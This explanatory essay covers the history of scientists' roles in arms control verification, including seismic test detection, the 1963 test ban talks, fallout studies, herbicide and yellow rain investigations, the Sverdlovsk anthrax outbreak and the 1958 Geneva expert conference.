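# Scientists in arms control: verification research and responsibility for dual-use work

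## What verification is and where scientists come in

In arms control, states agree to limit which kinds of weapons they build, how many they own, and whether and where they test them. Rivals seldom take each other's word, so much of the bargaining is about how each side could tell if the other cheated. Scientists came into arms control largely through that problem. They also had to decide what to do with their own knowledge that could be used for weapons.

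In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many times a year inspectors could visit places where they suspected a secret test. The Soviet Union would accept three of these on-site inspections, and the United States asked for seven. In April, President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the gap "should not be impossible to resolve" (*Telegram From the Department of State*, 1963).

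The dispute arose from a problem in seismology. Underground explosions and earthquakes both shake the ground, and the instruments of the day could not always distinguish a small test from a natural tremor. The FAS Newsletter's *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963), a report by the Federation of American Scientists on hearings in Congress, states that about 170 shallow earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union exceeded magnitude 4.0. Seismic magnitude is a logarithmic measure of a tremor's size, computed from recorded ground motion, and 4.0 corresponded to an explosion with a yield, or energy, of 2 or 3 kilotons of TNT. American stations could firmly identify 20 of the 170 as earthquakes. Another 75 showed some sign of being natural, and the remaining 75 were unexplained.

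Washington had earlier asked for 20 inspections, when it thought there were about two and a half times as many such earthquakes. Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, admitted to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the old estimate was wrong and had rested on very little data (*Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament*, 1963). The new figure of seven did not follow from the better estimate alone, though. Fisher pointed out that the 20 inspections would have applied only to the 70 or 80 events above magnitude 4.75, while the seven had to cover everything that stations could detect and locate.

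A hypothetical example shows how much the gap between three and seven inspections mattered. Fisher's staff reviewed an average year of Soviet tremors and found 30 to 40 that really worried them. Suppose there are 35, three of them secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always find the evidence if they visit the right one. With seven inspections, the chance of visiting at least one of the tests is 1 − (28 × 27 × 26)/(35 × 34 × 33), or about 50 per cent. With three inspections, it is about 24 per cent. Real inspectors would choose better than at random, but they might also search the right place and find nothing. Seismologists cannot say whether a 50 per cent risk of exposure is enough to stop a government from cheating.

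The negotiators never resolved their disagreement. In July they left underground tests out of the treaty. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin.

### The terms

Monitoring is the collection of measurements and records. Verification is the process by which the parties to an agreement use that evidence to judge whether the others comply. In the United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), a panel of government experts defined verification similarly, as the gathering and analysis of information "in order to make a judgement" about compliance. Even a network of seismometers that works perfectly therefore provides only monitoring until someone decides what its readings mean for the treaty.

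Detection means noticing that an event occurred, and identification means establishing what kind it was. This difference mattered in the test ban talks. Khrushchev had offered to allow three unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that all three sites lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes. He wrote that stations there would help detect tremors but doubted they would help as much in showing which ones were natural.

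A false alarm is a suspicion of cheating when nobody cheated, as when analysts mistake an earthquake for a nuclear test. Analysts can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before they call an event suspicious, but then they miss more real tests. More sensitive instruments do not solve this problem by themselves, because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, and analysts who can detect weaker tremors have many more to explain.

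An on-site inspection can settle a doubtful case, which is why Kennedy called inspections essential. Under some treaties, inspectors also visit sites where a state has declared an activity, even if no one suspects a violation. The drawback is that inspections bring foreigners near secret installations. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, told the senators that Moscow probably saw inspection as a one-sided concession, since it could learn of American tests easily enough from an open society. He also warned against focusing on the number of inspections, because even a hundred would give no assurance if the rules were wrong about who picks the tremor to investigate, how large an area the team may search, and who belongs to the team.

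Dual-use goods serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. Chlorine purifies drinking water, and armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. A ban on nuclear tests is fairly easy to verify because the tests are conspicuous. Dual-use goods are harder because an inspector may find the equipment and still not know its purpose. The United Nations panel warned that some such violations may be impossible to detect or to confirm as illicit. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, see the same problem in software, since an army can use an AI model built for logistics to choose targets.

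### From a rule to a response

Verification links a rule to an observable sign of a breach, then to a measurement of that sign, a judgement about what the measurement means, and a response. Scientists do most of the work of identifying and measuring the signs, and they share the judgement with politicians, who set the rules and decide the response.

Governments write the rules, but the rules they can sensibly write depend on what someone can check. If negotiators fit a ban too closely to the limits of the instruments, they show a violator how to evade it. The earlier American proposal gave a right of inspection only above magnitude 4.75, roughly 20 kilotons, because smaller explosions were hard to identify. Below that threshold it offered a three-year moratorium. Fisher told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that this worried him more than anything above the threshold, because a government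 planning secret tests would naturally keep them small enough that nobody had a right to inspect them.

Foreign governments cannot watch a secret test, so they need a trace that distinguishes it from innocent events. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) calls such traces signatures and observables, and finding them takes research. An explosion pushes the surrounding ground outward. An earthquake, in which rock slips along a fault, pulls it inward in some directions, so a station that records an inward first movement has good evidence of a natural event. Depth also helps identify earthquakes, because nobody can dig a test chamber tens of kilometres down. Fisher's staff used both signs, along with location, to remove events from their list. They dropped a tremor under the sea east of the Kuril Islands "fairly quickly"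 because of where it occurred.

The first ground movement from a small, distant seismic event is faint, and noise from wind, surf and traffic can mask it. The FAS Newsletter reported that seismologists had begun to lower instruments into deep wells and combine many of them in arrays, which made that first movement easier to read.

The judgement is partly scientific and partly political. Scientists can estimate how likely it is that a given tremor was an explosion, or how large a test might go undetected. Governments decide how much remaining doubt is acceptable, and the level they settle on is usually called adequate verification. Rusk said no system could be foolproof, so he asked for three things that were only partly a matter of seismology: a real deterrent to cheating, confidence that any test small enough to escape notice could not upset the military balance, and American readiness to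 resume testing if Moscow withdrew. The body that advised Kennedy on the matter consisted of cabinet members and heads of agencies, and his scientific adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sat with them.

People who agreed on many technical points could still disagree about the treaty. In letters that the FAS Newsletter reprinted, Fisher granted that single tests might go undetected but argued that an unlimited arms race was the greater danger. Senator Thomas Dodd considered the same admission the decisive reason to reject the treaty. He also disputed some of the science and held that methods of concealment were improving faster than methods of detection. Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. By March 1963 Senator J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, complained that a man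 was judged a patriot or "soft on communism" by whether his number was above or below a certain figure.

Response is the most political step, because even clear evidence of a breach obliges nobody to act. After signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, both superpowers held underground tests that sometimes leaked radioactive gas and particles across borders, possibly violating the treaty. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that both were spared public criticism over the leaks. By contrast, each side did accuse the other of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. That treaty had an elaborate inspection system and a joint commission for complaints, but the commission could not resolve the accusations, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) conclude that governments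 should raise such complaints early and in private, because positions harden once a dispute is public.

### Five agreements

Most of the history in the following sections concerns five agreements. The years are those in which states first signed them.

| Agreement | What it bans | How parties check it | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | Each government's own sensors, satellites and intelligence ("national technical means"); no inspections | In force; China and France never signed |
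| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons | No verification system; voluntary reports by states | In force |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | US and Soviet (now Russian) underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | Seismic measurement and, in some cases, measurement of the shock wave close to the explosion | In force since 1990 |
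| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons | Declarations by states, and inspections by an international organisation | In force since 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | A worldwide network of monitoring stations; on-site inspections once the treaty is in force | Not in force; the United States signed but never ratified |

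The third column varies widely, and many agreements have no check at all. Wan and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent provide for no oversight, though this figure is rough because they did the work in a two-day research event. Their scale runs from inspection by an independent body through self-reporting and consultation to no oversight. It has no obvious place for the 1963 treaty, which governments police with their own instruments. Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) handle this better in *Trust but Quantify*, which came out of the same event. They score 31 agreements on six features, including national technical means, the depth of access, the independence of the inspectors, and whether inspections happen automatically or only on request.

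Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty that limited the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

### The roles a scientist can take

Government advisers give technical advice to decision-makers, often in secret. Wiesner was one, as were the members of JASON, a group of mostly physicists. In 1995, JASON told the US government that it saw no technical reason against a lasting test ban, provided that the country could withdraw if its supreme interests required a test. Gronlund (2023), in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, credits JASON's study with a large effect on President Clinton's decision to sign the ban. She is a physicist who took part in some of the campaigns she describes, and her article contains one or two small errors, such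 as saying that Albert Einstein, who died in 1955, signed a 1957 appeal. Her claims about influence are therefore best read as a participant's.

A funded researcher works on a problem a sponsor sets. The corrected count of Soviet earthquakes came from such work at a US Air Force technical centre. An independent investigator gathers or calculates evidence without waiting for a government to ask. The physicist Joseph Rotblat did this from 1954, when he worked out that American officials were greatly understating the radioactivity from their tests.

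Some scientists act as unofficial go-betweens, talking to counterparts in a rival state while speaking only for themselves, which diplomats call Track II. The best-known example is the Pugwash Conferences, which Rotblat and the philosopher Bertrand Russell founded in 1957. Other scientists serve as inspectors, who go to the site, take samples and readings, and report what is there. Others are objectors, who refuse the work or leave it. Rotblat had left the wartime bomb project on moral grounds, and by May 1986 some 6,500 American academic scientists and engineers had pledged to take no money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space.

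As Rotblat's career suggests, one person can hold several of these roles, and they can conflict. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American scientists signed a statement in favour of sealed, unmanned seismic stations. Khrushchev took it for a proposal that Washington had accepted. Kennedy had to tell him that the signers were "speaking as individuals", that none represented the government and that none was a seismologist. A go-between is worth talking to partly because his own government may listen to him, but he can talk freely only while nobody mistakes him for its envoy.

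Funding creates a different conflict. In 1985 the Strategic Defense Initiative began offering grants to universities, and Gronlund quotes its office as saying that it was "trying to sell something to Congress" and that a name from MIT would help. A professor could do honest work on lasers under such a grant and still help promote a programme he thought unworkable. Inspectors also have divided loyalties when a government picks them. Under the American proposal of 1963, Washington would have named the key members of each team sent into the Soviet Union, and Soviet officials already feared that inspectors would spy.

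Secrecy is usually what troubles advisers most. At the March 1963 hearing, Senator Hubert Humphrey asked how the public could judge the American detection system if every discussion of it had to be "hush-hush". Rusk answered that the system was better than he could say in public. Scientists with access to the secret figures were in the same position, since they knew whether the treaty's critics were right about detection but were not free to tell them.

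## Independent measurement of fallout and chemical harm

Scientists without access to secret figures could still measure some kinds of harm. During the Cold War, a few looked for fallout in children's teeth, herbicide damage in the forests of Vietnam, and traces of banned weapons in South-East Asia and the Soviet Union. Some of their results strengthened the case for a ban, while others weakened an accusation that a government had broken one.

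Most of this work relied on comparison. A toxin on a leaf means little unless researchers know the background level, the amount that would be there anyway. They find it by measuring controls, which are samples from places or times that the suspected cause could not have reached.

### Strontium in children's teeth

A nuclear explosion produces strontium-90, a radioactive substance chemically similar to calcium, so the body builds it into bones and teeth. In 1958 the Committee for Nuclear Information in St Louis began asking parents for their children's baby teeth. Its booklet, *Baby Tooth Survey*, described the teeth as "an irreplaceable source of scientific information" about how much strontium-90 people absorbed. A tooth takes up strontium mostly while it is forming and keeps it until it falls out years later, so a collection sorted by year of birth is a record of past exposure.

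Volunteers led by the physician Louise Reiss collected almost 15,000 teeth in the first year and almost 300,000 by 1970, according to the Becker Medical Library at Washington University in St Louis. A laboratory at the university's dental school crushed the teeth and measured their radioactivity. The US Public Health Service paid for the equipment, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia, and the builders shielded the radiation counter with steel from the hull of a First World War battleship. Without a shield, natural radiation in the room could have masked the faint signal from a tooth.

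Strontium-90 has no natural background, so children born before the large tests served as a control. *Incisors in the heartland*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that the average St Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much of it in their teeth as a child born in 1950. The Becker library gives a hundredfold rise for children born between 1945 and 1965. These multiples sound alarming partly because the starting levels were close to zero, and they depend heavily on the starting year. Strontium levels also rose and fell with the pace of the tests, which is better evidence that testing was responsible.

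The dates suggest that the survey played a smaller part in the 1963 treaty than some accounts claim. The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) credits it with persuading Kennedy to sign, and Knox (2025), in *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States*, writes that evidence of this type convinced leaders. But the laboratory started work only in 1961, and a child born in 1963 would not lose a first tooth until about 1969, so nobody had the fiftyfold figure during the treaty debate. The Senate did hear early results from Eric Reiss, a Washington University physician who testified for the treaty. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) claim only that the survey helped with ratification, which fits the dates better.

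The teeth also left the main question open. They showed that fallout reached children but not that it made anyone ill.

### How many victims?

The chemist Linus Pauling campaigned on the harm from fallout. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition, signed by thousands of scientists, for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. Later that year he published an estimate that 30 megatons of tests (a megaton is 1,000 kilotons) would cause 55,000 children to be born with gross physical or mental defects (recounted in von Hippel, 2022, *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*).

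A few months before Pauling's estimate appeared, Andrei Sakharov, then designing hydrogen bombs for the Soviet Union, published a similar calculation in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects* (1958). Every nuclear explosion releases neutrons, which nitrogen in the air captures, turning into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that lasts for thousands of years and enters all living things. Cosmic rays make carbon-14 in the same way, at a rate that physicists had measured. Sakharov used this natural background to work out how much radiation each new atom would eventually deliver to human tissue. For a one-megaton explosion, he got a total dose of 0.00075 roentgens over all the generations exposed to the carbon.

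Sakharov assumed a future population of 30 billion. He estimated from experiments with mice that one roentgen causes a hereditary disease in one person in 10,000, and he tripled that rate to cover cancer and other illnesses. This gives 30 billion × 0.00075 × 0.0003, or 6,750 victims per megaton, which he gave as 6,600 because he rounded at intermediate steps. He then added half as many again for strontium and caesium, for a total of about 10,000 victims per megaton. This total includes people with hereditary diseases such as haemophilia and diabetes as well as deaths.

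The estimate assumes that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Sakharov defended this assumption by arguing that a single ionisation can alter a gene. If radiation did no harm below some threshold, his total could fall to almost zero. Counting patients cannot settle the question because, as von Hippel points out, the extra cases could not be distinguished from the far larger number with other causes.

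Von Hippel repeated the calculation with modern figures for all 440 megatons that governments exploded in the atmosphere up to 1980. He estimated that carbon-14 would cause between 1.3 and 5.2 million serious illnesses, while Sakharov's method gives about 3 million. The agreement is partly luck, because two of Sakharov's errors roughly cancelled out. He assumed a future population three times the one United Nations scientists now use, and he underestimated the risk of cancer. The hereditary damage, which Sakharov worked out in the most detail, remains the least certain part of the estimate. Researchers have not been able to demonstrate it in the best-studied group, the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

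Edward Teller, the leading American advocate of the hydrogen bomb, maintained that the risk from fallout was small. He argued that cigarettes would shorten lives far more, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). Teller could have been right about that without contradicting Sakharov. By Sakharov's figures, the carbon from the 50 megatons he believed countries had tested so far would at first harm about 40 people a year out of 30 billion. That is a small risk for any individual, but it adds up to 330,000 people over thousands of years.

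The disagreement was therefore about whether to add up tiny risks to people who were far away or not yet born. Sakharov thought it was necessary, because the victims would include citizens of neutral countries and future generations, who could not defend themselves. Others had compared the harm from tests to that from car accidents. Sakharov answered that cars improve people's lives and that the law can punish a careless driver, whereas nobody could prove which deaths a test had caused.

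Teller also told President Eisenhower that more testing would lead to "virtually clean weapons", which would get nearly all their energy from fusion and produce very little fallout. According to von Hippel, this turned Eisenhower against a test ban. In December 1957, the Soviet physicist O. I. Leipunskii pointed out that even a bomb that got all its energy from fusion would make carbon-14, because fusion also releases neutrons.

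Sakharov's paper attracted no public notice in the West, where he was unknown. At home he argued to Khrushchev that the next large tests were not all necessary, and Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. The Soviet Union exploded 236 megatons between 1958 and 1962. Sakharov later had more success urging his government to accept a ban on all tests except underground ones. The 1963 treaty took that form, and it dealt with most of the fallout he had worried about.

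### Herbicides in Vietnam

American forces began spraying herbicides over South Vietnam in 1961 to strip the enemy's forest cover and destroy its crops. By the end of 1969 they had sprayed about 5.5 million acres, counting repeat sprayings. That year the American Association for the Advancement of Science asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to lead a study of the effects on land and people.

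Meselson had already tried to change American policy on chemical and biological weapons from inside the government and by petition. As a government consultant in 1963, he wrote a critical report that drew on a lot of secret information. He later thought the secrecy had weakened the report, because few people were allowed to read it. In 1967 he helped deliver a petition from about 5,000 scientists to President Johnson, who seems to have ignored it. *Matthew Meselson and the United States Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare* (2019), the online copy of a chapter from the 1970s, describes both episodes.

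The Herbicide Assessment Commission had four members and spent about six weeks in Vietnam in August and September 1970. It depended on the army's helicopters because fighting made most of the sprayed land unsafe. Constable and Meselson (1971) report in *The Ecological Impact of Large Scale Defoliation in Vietnam* that the Pentagon withheld the records of where it had sprayed in earlier years and which chemicals it had used. The team could therefore seldom match the damage to a particular chemical or to the number of sprayings.

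The team could compare sprayed forest with unsprayed forest of the same type. Its members flew over most of the country's coastal mangroves and estimated that herbicides had destroyed about half of them, or some 350,000 acres. They landed at several sites last sprayed three years earlier and found a few weeds but no mangrove seedlings. Inland, where they could not land, spraying appeared to have killed most of the larger trees and let bamboo take over.

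The team's most damaging evidence concerned the crop programme, which was supposed to destroy food that enemy soldiers grew for themselves. Army officers told the team that nobody lived in the Song Re valley, which planes had recently sprayed, but the team's photographs showed hundreds of dwellings. The officers said the enemy had recently planted extensive new fields there, but the fields matched a 1965 army aerial survey. They took the terraced rice fields as proof that North Vietnamese were farming there, because the Montagnards, the region's hill people, supposedly did not build terraces. According to the army's own manuals, the Montagnards had done so for decades. Meselson later obtained an official figure of 17,000 civilians in the valley.

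The health study was much weaker. In Tay Ninh, a heavily sprayed province, the team found a higher rate of stillbirths than an army study had reported for any provincial hospital. Constable and Meselson considered the army study uninformative because so much of its data came from Saigon, which had not been sprayed. They also acknowledged that their own methods could have missed a tenfold increase in birth defects among exposed people.

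In December 1970, three days before the commission presented its findings in public, the White House announced that it would phase out herbicides in Vietnam. Officials had already seen the findings. A letter from the AAAS Herbicide Assessment Commission (1970) shows that the commission had also sent a report on the crop programme to the American ambassador in Saigon, with a copy to the military commander. Given the timing, the findings probably contributed to the decision, but they were not the only pressure. Before the team arrived, the United States had suspended Agent Orange, the most widely used herbicide, because laboratory studies suggested that one of its ingredients caused birth defects in rodents. The Harvard Crimson's *DOD Reconsiders Defoliants After Meselson Report* reports that the Pentagon then commissioned the National Academy of Sciences to study the subject in depth.

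The commission also brought home frozen fish, which led to a better test for dioxin, a contaminant of Agent Orange. In 1970 standard methods could not detect dioxin in food below ten parts per billion, although less than one part per billion of body weight could kill a guinea pig, so a negative result did not show that food was safe. Meselson and his student Robert Baughman spent two years developing a method about 10,000 times as sensitive, and they found up to 0.8 parts per billion in the fish.

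### Yellow rain

In 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxin weapons in South-East Asia. Refugees from Laos, many from the Hmong minority, described attacks with a yellow substance that fell from the sky and left people sick or dead. The Americans had leaves and rocks with yellow spots, and blood and urine from alleged victims. The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy* reports that, according to some academic experts, these samples contained more mycotoxins (fungal poisons) than occur naturally in Asia. If the charge was true, the Soviet Union had helped to break the Biological Weapons Convention.

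Meselson had advised four previous administrations, but Reagan's did not consult him about yellow rain, according to *Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces*, a 1984 press report. He began a private inquiry with specialists in pollen, bees and chemical weapons. Many of the yellow spots were full of pollen, which is a poor way to spread a poison. The grains were also hollow, so they had probably passed through a bee. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, the region's giant honeybees digest the protein inside a pollen grain but not its shell.

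The group compared the yellow spots with droppings known to come from Asian honeybees, and the two matched in size, colour and texture. One objection was that scattered droppings could hardly look like rain. Meselson and the bee biologist Thomas Seeley went to Thailand and found what they said was the first evidence that the local honeybees make mass flights to defecate. In a published letter, Ashton, Meselson and colleagues concluded that yellow rain was "probably" the faeces of honeybees. They added that government laboratories had not yet released several of their own studies.

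The bees accounted for the yellow spots but not for the toxins. The group found that leaves with the spots did not have significantly higher mycotoxin levels than other plants in South-East Asia. This finding matters more than the pollen because the American case depended on levels above the natural background. Meselson also believed that a University of Minnesota laboratory had accidentally contaminated the State Department sample in which it found toxin.

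Blind controls can reveal such a mistake. An outsider codes the samples, adds some known to be clean, and tells the laboratory which is which only after it has reported its results. If the clean samples test positive, the fault lies in the laboratory. But blind controls cannot establish where a sample has been. A leaf from a Laotian village might pass through several hands on its way to an American laboratory, and unless each person records what they did with it, nobody can later prove where it came from or what it touched. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention now follow strict rules for both blind controls and custody records.

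The accusation still has defenders, and the bee theory does not resolve all their arguments. In a debate with Meselson in The Harvard Crimson's *Bumblebees or the Soviet Union?* (1983), a defender named Schwartzstein objected that toxic substances do not come out of bees. One critic asked in 1985 whether Meselson's group had tested ordinary bee droppings for the toxins. A State Department official called the bee theory "pure speculation" and said the government had plenty of evidence from other sources, which outsiders could not examine.

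Some scholars of Hmong history object most to how Meselson's account treats the witnesses. He attributed the reported illnesses and deaths to natural diseases such as cholera and dysentery. His critics reply, correctly, that identifying the spots as bee droppings does not establish what made people ill, since a chemical attack could have happened where bees had also left droppings. But the spots were the main physical evidence for an attack. Without them, the charge depends on disputed toxin measurements and on testimony that nobody could check at the site, which is too little to show that a state broke a treaty. The United States has never withdrawn the accusation.

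### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

Meselson was slower to recognize that a Soviet explanation was false. In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 64 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million east of the Ural mountains. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies said people had inhaled spores that escaped from a military laboratory.

In August 1986, after several requests, Meselson travelled to Moscow to question four physicians who had dealt with the outbreak. *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986) records their account that a factory at Aramil, near Sverdlovsk, had failed to sterilise a 29-ton batch of animal feed made from slaughterhouse waste. They said that private owners had fed it to their animals and that some had illegally sold meat from the sick ones. According to the physicians, laboratories had found the same strain of anthrax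 in the feed, the meat and the patients. They also showed him autopsy photographs and said that the victims' lungs were undamaged.

Two of the physicians repeated the account in the United States in 1988. Meselson and three future co-authors found it plausible but wanted more evidence from patient records and autopsies. Some details in his Moscow notes already fitted the account poorly. No two patients came from the same household, which would be surprising if families had eaten tainted meat together, and about 30 per cent worked at a single ceramics factory. The physicians attributed the factory cases to a delivery of infected beef. Meselson could not test any of this from Moscow, because all his evidence came from the people whose account he was judging.

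Meselson got into Sverdlovsk only in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and his team returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team rebuilt the list of victims from other sources. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how they did it. The team started with a government list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate their families, and compared it with gravestones, hospital lists and local pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin led interviews with survivors and with relatives and friends of the dead to find out where each patient had been before falling ill. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported that the pathologists had meanwhile published their own evidence, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

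The team then mapped 66 patients by where they had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Sixty of them fell in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19, the military microbiology laboratory, to the edge of the city. The ceramics factory lay inside the strip. Sheep or cattle had died of anthrax in six villages farther out along the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the laboratory.

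Five of the patients lived and worked outside the strip but had attended military reserve classes inside it, and those classes began on Monday 2 April. The first patient fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, according to readings from the city's airport that the team obtained from an archive in Colorado. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2 per cent of the readings showed a wind in that direction. The team concluded that the spores had escaped during the day on 2 April. Tainted meat could not easily explain why the cases lay in a line that matched the wind direction.

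Some documents mention the slaughter of a sheep on 28 March, five days before the supposed release, although the earliest animal deaths with a confirmed diagnosis of anthrax date from 5 April. None of the patients who had inhaled spores was under 24, which the team could not explain. The team's estimate of the amount released ranges from a few milligrams to nearly a gram, because researchers disagree about how many spores it takes to infect a person. These gaps leave uncertain how large the accident was and who was most vulnerable, but they do not provide another explanation for the map.

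The study came too late to affect the original dispute. President Boris Yeltsin had already said in May 1992 that the KGB admitted a military cause, though the head of his own disarmament committee then doubted it. In The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, Meselson called the team's results "definitive proof". They were strong proof of where the spores came from, but whether the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention depended on what the staff of Compound 19 had been doing with anthrax. Officials there said they had been working on a vaccine, and the team did not interview anyone inside the compound.

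## The Geneva expert talks on detecting nuclear tests

In 1958, before agreeing on a treaty, governments asked scientists to work out whether a country could carry out a nuclear test without being detected. Meselson's team, by contrast, reached Sverdlovsk 13 years after the outbreak, and no government had sent it.

Washington had argued since 1946 that an arms control agreement without a control system was worthless. Moscow generally wanted the ban first and the controls afterwards. President Eisenhower proposed that experts from both sides study the technical questions. Khrushchev at first refused, saying that technical experts could not solve a political problem. Eisenhower answered on 28 April 1958 that such studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect", and Khrushchev agreed in May. Richards and Zavales point out that the two governments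 read this sentence differently. The Soviets saw the talks as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, told reporters that the scientists would treat detection "as a purely scientific technical matter" and would need no political guidance. But the choice of delegates was political. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes the three Americans as an opponent of a test ban (the physicist Ernest Lawrence), a moderate supporter (Robert Bacher) and a neutral chairman (James Fisk). The Soviet delegation, led by the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

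### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

A deep underground explosion leaves no debris in the air, so distant observers can detect it only by the shaking of the ground. The experts considered only the fastest seismic wave, the P-wave (for *primus*, because it arrives first), which travels through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. If several stations record when it arrives, seismologists can calculate where the wave started.

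Telling whether an earthquake or an explosion caused a seismic signal is harder than detecting the signal. The clue was an inward first movement, which only an earthquake produces and which a distant station records as downward motion. Upward first motions at every station do not rule out an earthquake, because the stations may all lie in directions where the fault pushed outward.

The experts accepted only the direction of first motion as a way to tell earthquakes from explosions. They agreed that at least five stations had to record a clear first motion if the system was to identify 90 per cent of earthquakes. They wanted several stations because an earthquake can move the ground upward at any one of them, as an explosion does. If an earthquake had an even chance of doing so at any given station, it would look like a possible explosion half the time with one station, but only one time in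 32 with five.

This method can rule out an explosion but not confirm one, so inspectors would have to visit any sites that remained suspicious. Western experts also pointed out that anyone could make a seismic station record an upward motion as a downward one by switching a few wires, so they would not rely on stations that the suspected country ran by itself.

### A network designed from one explosion

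When the Conference of Experts opened on 1 July 1958, scientists had recorded only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton American test Rainier of September 1957. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that seismic stations had detected Rainier no more than 250 miles (400 kilometres) away. After scientists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording in Alaska. According to Richards and Zavales, the Alaskan record shows many other signals of similar size within the same 24 hours. An analyst who did not already know when Rainier went off would have had little reason to pick out its signal.

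The Soviet scientists believed that theory and data from TNT explosions could make up for the lack of tests. The Americans thought the Rainier data were too inconsistent to extrapolate from. As a result, the delegations proposed different worldwide networks.

| Network | Stations on land | Expected performance |
|---|---|---|
| Existing seismic stations | Not specified | Identify 5% of events equivalent to 1 kt or more, 50% at 5 kt or more, 90% at 20 kt or more (Western estimate) |
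| Soviet plan | 100 to 110 | Monitor tests down to 1 kt with help from existing stations (disputed by the West) |
| American estimate | About 650 | Identify 90% at 1 kt or more |
| British compromise | 160 to 170, plus about 10 ships | Identify 90% at 5 kt or more, and a small percentage at 1 kt |

Fedorov's team had spaced its posts to pick up the sound of explosions in the atmosphere. Two young American physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown, started from the five-station rule for first motion and arrived at 650 posts. Scoville explains in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for American intelligence officers, that with only 100 posts, five of them would never get a clear first motion from a 1-kiloton explosion. Fedorov indicated that his government would not accept 650. William Penney, who led the British delegation, then proposed the intermediate network, in which each post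 would have an array of about ten seismometers.

Relaxing the standard from 1 to 5 kilotons reduced the number of stations by about three-quarters. Seismologists could work out how many stations each standard required, but the choice of standard depended on how much a country could gain from secret tests of a few kilotons.

The Soviets accepted the Western figure, although by their own method a 5-kiloton standard required only 130 stations. The Western figure meant 15 to 20 posts on Soviet territory, each with a staff of 30 or more. The Soviets also agreed that aircraft could collect radioactive debris over a country's territory with foreign observers on board, and that inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site of a suspicious event. Scoville took these concessions as evidence that Moscow did not plan to cheat. He added that a government planning to cheat would hardly have pressed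 for a system sensitive to 1 kiloton, as the Soviets did. The inference is reasonable, though the network the Soviets first proposed would have been far less sensitive than they claimed.

The two sides agreed most easily where they had plenty of data. The Soviets had calculated from theory how far away instruments could detect the sound of an atmospheric explosion. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real tests and found much shorter distances. After some argument, the Soviets accepted the Western figures almost unchanged.

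In their final report of 21 August, the experts concluded that "a workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, within stated limits. Eisenhower called this "a most important conclusion", especially because the Soviet experts had agreed to it, and he offered to begin negotiations. But the report did not settle who would decide on inspections. The Western experts expected the network to leave 10 per cent of events above 5 kilotons unidentified, and estimates of the number of unidentified events ranged from 20 a year (the Soviet figure) to 100 (the American one). The West wanted all of them open to inspection. The Soviets wanted each case decided by a commission on which every member had a veto. Teller objected that the experts had ignored deliberate evasion, and he compared the problem to a contest between the police and a bootlegger, in which the bootlegger has a great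 advantage.

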